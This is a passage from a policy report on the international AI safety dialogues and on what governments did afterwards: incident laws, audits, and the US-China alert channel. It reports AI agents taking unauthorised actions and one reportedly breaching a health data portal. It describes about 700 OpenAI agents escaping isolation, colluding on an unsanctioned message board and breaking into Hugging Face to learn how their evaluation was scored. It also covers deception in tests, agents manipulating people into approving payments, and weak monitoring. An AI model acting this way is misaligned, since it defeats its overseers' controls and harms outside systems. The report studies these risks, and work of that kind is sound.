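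In the same week as the Shanghai meeting, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released a risk management framework with red lines and early-warning indicators. It covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, self-replication, strategic deception and collusion between AI systems. A companion report evaluates 18 models against these limits. This shows that a laboratory can turn broad prohibitions into tests. However, the two organizations chose the limits themselves, while the Shanghai signatories wanted limits that countries would agree on and outsiders could check.

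### Can developers design safety into a trained system?

The third request was for research on AI that is safe by design rather than through protections added later. This is hard because, as Yao pointed out at the conference, AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms.

Developers choose a large language model's structure, its data and the measure of success, and training then adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. The resulting model has no line of code that forbids deception. Russell (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that such models are opaque because nobody knows their internal principles of operation, and warned that this causes severe problems for safety and regulation. Developers can't protect the part of a model that makes it honest from change if they don't know which part that is.

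Developers can work around this problem by accepting that the model is opaque and building safety into the software around it. A company could let an AI agent draft payments while a conventional program blocks any payment that a person has not approved. Engineers can read that program and, if it is simple enough, prove that it will always block unapproved payments. But the agent might persuade the person to approve a harmful payment. Bengio warned of this kind of manipulation at a UN forum in September 2026, according to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026).

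Another approach is to check what the model produces. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's SafeWork-V1 project explores formal verification, or mathematical proof, for code written by AI agents. A proof can show that a program meets its specification even if nobody understands the model that wrote it, but not that the specification covers everything that matters. Most requests to an AI system have no formal specification, and nobody can define mathematically what makes, for example, advice to a grieving customer safe.

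The laboratory also trained a model called SafeWork-R1 using reinforcement learning that rewards safer behaviour. This intervenes earlier than a filter on the finished product, but it does not guarantee safety. Developers still have to test the trained model to see whether the rewards worked, and a deceptive model could pass those tests.

Under a stricter form of safe-by-design, developers could predict which actions a system will never take, and explain why, before they build it. That would probably require a much better science of training or a different kind of AI. Fourteen months after the Shanghai meeting, Bengio was still asking the Security Council for international agreements to promote safe-by-design methods.

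### Do artificial tests reveal anything about ordinary use?

Critics of the evidence on deception object that most of it comes from artificial tests, in which researchers invent a situation where a model gains by misbehaving and then report that it misbehaved. One witness who shares the signatories' concern conceded part of this to Canadian parliamentarians. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, the witness said the behaviour had appeared in test environments and looked "kind of silly", since the models made foolish mistakes and planned their deceptions out loud. But the witness argued that developers intend to build much more capable systems, which may not be so clumsy.

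Some invented numbers help to clarify this dispute. Suppose that breaking a rule would help a model in one task out of 10,000, and that it breaks the rule in 20% of those cases. Researchers who create these cases deliberately will see misconduct in one run out of five, while someone who watches 1,000 ordinary tasks has a 98% chance of seeing none. The critics are right that 20% is a poor guide to ordinary use, where the rate is one in 50,000. But at 10 million tasks a day, the model will break the rule about 200 times.

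A staged test therefore needs to be paired with an estimate of how often the tempting situation arises. Broader measurements may help, such as the new benchmark of how often models cheat on various tasks that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, also signed the Shanghai statement.

Later progress has undercut another objection to the forecast about future systems, that AI was no longer improving much. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argued that gains from training larger models had stalled in 2024, and that newer methods had brought smaller improvements, mostly in fields such as mathematics and coding. If AI had stopped improving then, its attempts at deception might have remained clumsy.

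Readers may also distrust warnings from companies that could benefit from them. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, argues that people should take Anthropic's warning seriously without letting it entrench American laboratories or escalate rivalry with Beijing. This suspicion applies less to the Shanghai statement, because most of its signatories work outside the AI companies and many are Chinese.

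By 2026 the evidence went beyond staged deception. According to Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken 19 unauthorised actions. These happened during controlled cybersecurity evaluations and caused no known harm, so they are better evidence of how agents behave under test than in everyday use. Shao describes an incident that fits the critics' demand better, in which an OpenAI agent reportedly breached a data portal linked to Australia's public healthcare system in June.

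In the best-documented case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers.

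OpenAI had meant the agents to be isolated, and large numbers of them defeated that control, though a critic could still object that a hacking test encourages hacking. The incident strongly supports what the Shanghai signatories had said a year earlier about existing systems. It supports their forecast less strongly, because trying to find out how a test is scored falls far short of seeking permanent freedom from human control. A behavioural red line against unauthorised break-ins would cover this case however little harm it did, whereas the Beijing line on cyberattacks applied only to those causing serious financial losses or equivalent harm.

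METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, from October 2026, reached a more reassuring conclusion about catastrophic risk. Anthropic had judged that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

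At the UN forum, Bengio named three conditions that together make an AI system seriously dangerous: a misaligned goal, enough capability to pursue it, and an environment that lets it act. METR's reassurance rests mostly on limits in capability, which developers are working to remove. *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* quotes Bengio as "almost certain" that some systems will get through human defences if capabilities keep growing and alignment remains unsolved. To apply July's conclusion to a stronger model, Anthropic would need new evidence about that model's goals and better monitoring than METR found.

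## What has been done about the proposals since?

By December 2026, governments had acted on some of the less demanding requests in the Venice and Shanghai statements but had done very little about the more demanding ones. The table lists the main requests with the closest existing measure for each.

| Request | Nearest measure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | A definition of an incident that countries share |
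| Independent audits | Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 | Audits before each release |
| Government review of safety cases | A voluntary US framework for early access to models | Published thresholds and criteria |
| Contact between states, with tripwires | The US-China dialogue and incident channel | Agreed triggers and responses |
| Safety institutes | An international network, and CnAISDA in China | A Chinese institute that tests models itself |
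| Global red lines | A public appeal to the United Nations | A list that governments accept |
| Verification research | A shared research agenda | Independent funds on the scale requested |
| An international body with penalties | UN forums and a new organisation in Shanghai | Power to inspect or punish |

### Incident reports, audits and approval before release

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report incidents. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, so the threat of bad publicity may deter developers more than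 the fine.

These laws create something like the domestic half of the Venice plan, in which each country has an authority that receives reports of incidents. The plan also called for these authorities to tell one another about incidents. American states don't conduct foreign policy, so the federal government would have to pass the reports to other governments.

Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The Venice signatories wanted audits before deployment. Under an annual schedule, a company that releases a new model every two months could release five between one audit and the next.

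The Trump administration has come closest to government approval of a safety case. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. The signatories had wanted states to be able to hold back a dangerous model, but also wanted thresholds set in advance and a written argument that experts could examine. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

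### The alert channel between Washington and Beijing

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the US and Chinese governments agreed at a Beijing summit in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. In Manhattan on 20 September, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials. The discussion did not cover chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). This is close to what the Venice signatories meant by carving out AI safety from the rest of the rivalry.

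Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement, but each government then announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly the same. The main difference is that the American one refers to "SI" (super intelligence), Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind.

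In November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. In September, however, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shortly before the next summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

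The leaders met again in Shenzhen later in November. According to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards.

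The channel therefore falls short of a tripwire, since the two governments have announced no agreed triggers or responses. Either government can choose to tell the other that something has gone wrong. The official Chinese translation of the Venice statement had already softened "tripwires" into an early-warning mechanism, which is roughly what the two governments have agreed to build. Nothing they have published shows whether Washington would have had to report July's break-in at Hugging Face.

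### Institutes, red lines and a new organisation in Shanghai

Ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, two months after the Venice meeting. China was not among them. Its counterpart to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), was launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study of the association, came out in June 2025, the month that MIRI's memo mistakenly gives as the association's founding date.

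Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad and advise the government. It is a coalition of existing institutions, with its address and telephone number at Tsinghua. Members such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory test models, but CnAISDA, unlike the British and American institutes, showed few signs of doing so itself. It raises the standing of experts including Yao, Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, who advises China's State Council. In July 2025 an official of China's main planning agency said publicly that institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government", which Concordia AI called the first such confirmation.

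At the same event, CnAISDA released updated voluntary safety commitments. Five more companies signed, bringing the total to 22, and all of them promised to assess the risk of misuse in high-risk settings. The new version doesn't define the frontier risks it mentions, and Concordia AI found the companies' published practices fairly generic.

Red lines have plenty of support among people who can't enact them, but progress has been mostly rhetorical. In 2025 more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state urged the UN to set binding limits on AI development. The UN has since held a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the consultations before it drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The United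 States took part only at working level, and its speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth.

Verification research has an agenda and some official backing. Yao sits on the steering committee of *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which followed a scientific exchange in May. The other members include Bengio, Russell, Song and Zhang, an official of Singapore's media regulator, and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They serve as individuals, so their membership doesn't commit any government or company to paying for the work. The funds the scientists asked for in Venice would have required a significant fraction of the world's AI research spending.

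China's answer to the request for an international body is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), established in Shanghai in July 2026. When Premier Li Qiang proposed it a year earlier, its announced aims were cooperation on innovation, inclusive development and coordinated governance, but not inspection or penalties. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, commenting in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, sees WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over global governance and to get poorer countries to use Chinese technology. The body proposed in Venice would have needed both China and the United States as members. Schaefer wants to see a broader range of countries join WAICO before she believes it is gaining traction.

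### What did Xi mean by "loss of control"?

China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended. In the safety section, the tenth of 13 points, China proposes risk testing, sharing information about threats, emergency response and more research into making AI interpretable. Under another heading, it suggests platforms for countries to recognise each other's safety assessments. Much of this resembles the Venice statement, whose signatories also wanted countries to recognise each other's frameworks. But Concordia AI notes that the plan was issued under the conference's name rather than the central government's, and that no public body is responsible for carrying it out.

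The two documents also differ in what they call a public good. In Venice the scientists applied the term to AI *safety*. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs applies it to AI itself, calling the technology "an international public good that benefits humanity". Treating safety as a public good leads to joint work against catastrophe, while treating AI as one leads to sharing the technology. In 2026 Xi spoke of the "international public goods" that China provides, then offered developing countries 5,000 training places and an AI weather-warning system.

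The framework of red lines and warning indicators from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI is closer to what the scientists meant, but it is voluntary guidance for developers.

On 17 July 2026, Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference. He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, and near the end he called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The IDAIS scientists use the phrase "loss of control" for their worst fear. The phrase appears in the full text of Xi (2026), *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, but not in the summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026).

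Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina, knows of no earlier occasion when Xi spoke of loss of control over AI specifically, but she doubts that he meant what alignment researchers mean by it. "Controllability" is an old theme in Chinese policy and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay published in the Communist Party's leading theory journal the day before the speech pointed to a broad concern with preserving human judgement and power. However, Xi also distinguished "inherent" risks of AI from secondary ones, which Arcesati thinks could reflect worry about flaws in the models themselves.

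Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" in the same words. She says Chinese leaders treated the safety of large models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind, and pay more attention now that those models are near the frontier. She leaves open whether the motive is strategic or opportunistic. If Beijing required developers to test for deception or self-copying before release, it would hardly matter which sense of "control" Xi had in mind. Schaefer expects more testing before release, but Lu says the current rules put only modest requirements on the underlying models.

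### Did the dialogues cause any of this?

Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the four founders, has made the strongest claim about the dialogues' influence. FAR.AI's page about the Venice meeting quotes him as saying that IDAIS results had served as "a critical and credible source of references for many governments", including China's, when they wrote policy. He named no policy, and he was speaking in September 2024, before nearly everything in the table existed. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, offers some outside support by listing the Oxford and Beijing statements among unofficial initiatives that informed later official negotiations.

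The scientists have had access to officials. Besides the meetings with officials at the dialogues, Hinton met a Chinese vice minister of science and technology during the 2025 conference. Chen Jining, the Shanghai party secretary who received Yao and Hinton that week, presided a year later over the ceremony at which Xi gave his warning. None of this shows what the officials concluded from the conversations.

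CnAISDA is the most likely example of real influence. Yao, Fu and Xue all signed the Shanghai statement, and Singer and colleagues describe the association as a victory for a group that had long warned of catastrophic risks. They also thought a 2025 speech by Xi might reflect the group's influence. But they trace the association to several international contacts, including the British summit of 2023 and a public statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety. Chinese experts who took part in all of these would have brought home much the same ideas from each.

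Parallel summits make the statements' influence even harder to trace. Incident reporting, audits and testing were on many agendas by 2024, so their presence in a law is weak evidence of where legislators got them. A more distinctive proposal would be easier to trace, such as the demand made in Oxford and Beijing that a third of AI research budgets go to safety, but none of the measures described here includes it.

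Governments also had reasons of their own. Singer and colleagues think Beijing backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions. The former American officials in Chow's report defended talks with China, saying the talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed the alert channel. The scientists may have made such a proposal sound more normal, but nobody outside the closed meetings can check.

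The Pugwash comparison shows what better evidence would look like. About thirty scientists first met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957, and Noema credits the conferences with a part in the conventions on chemical and biological weapons and in three nuclear agreements: the partial test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the treaty that limited missile defences. The test ban came six years after the first meeting, and IDAIS is only three years old, so it is not behind that pace. Its task is harder, though, because private companies build most frontier AI, while governments owned the nuclear weapons. Verification would also be harder. The 1963 test ban did not cover underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections, and a training run is far harder to detect from abroad than an explosion.

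The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, weighed the benefits and risks of such meetings in *International AI Safety Dialogues* (2023). It considered them a promising way to reduce risk, but warned that they could also increase interest in AI capabilities or spread knowledge of how to build them. One of the report's authors now runs SAIF, so the organisers know these dangers well, but the report is not an independent judgement on their work. Public statements about registration and audits reveal little technical knowledge. Only the participants can say whether the private sessions reveal as little.

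### The London forecast

Yao and the other founders met again at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, where the scientists shifted their focus from AI systems escaping control to people misusing AI. They argued that AI was letting less skilled people cause harm and increasing the harm that anyone could cause. They wrote that in two years frontier systems had gone from performing well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them on biology tasks such as laboratory troubleshooting. They asked for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. They also asked developers who publish model weights to filter dangerous biological material out of the training data, because nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public.

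On cyberattacks, they wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a release, this time through "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They also forecast that within a year non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain access to "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities", and said some damage was already likely. In the English text printed by Tsinghua AIR, the stakes are given as trillions of dollars and millions of lives, but in its Chinese text they are hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

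Anthropic and British ministers already had similar concerns. On 7 April Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, 2026). Two days before the London meeting, the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis told business leaders that AI models were becoming able to do work that had required rare expertise (*AI cyber threats*, 2026). In June the intelligence agencies of the "Five Eyes" countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) gave an even shorter timeline in a joint statement: "not years, it is months" (quoted in CARE, *Intelligence agencies warn that AI is months away from causing havoc*, 2026).

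Attacks have since become more common. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, with attackers using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, at least a sevenfold rise in the daily rate. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that many of these breaches are thought to involve AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek.

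So the scientists were right that attacks would spread and that defenders were unprepared, but the claim about state-level capabilities is harder to confirm. The British agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. In April the agency's chief executive had said that most of the gravest incidents in Britain came directly or indirectly from states (Daily Maverick, 2026). Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that analysed the Five Eyes statement, expects the most advanced AI-enabled operations to remain largely with states, which have the money, data and expertise to adapt models.

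The one-year forecast, which runs until April 2027, is also open to interpretation because the signatories predicted *access* to certain capabilities without listing them. If a model on general sale can find and exploit flaws that only a state's hackers could have found a few years ago, the forecast has arguably come true already, whether or not anyone has used the model that way. On a stricter reading, it would come true only if a small group with little money or skill carried out an attack that used to require a state.
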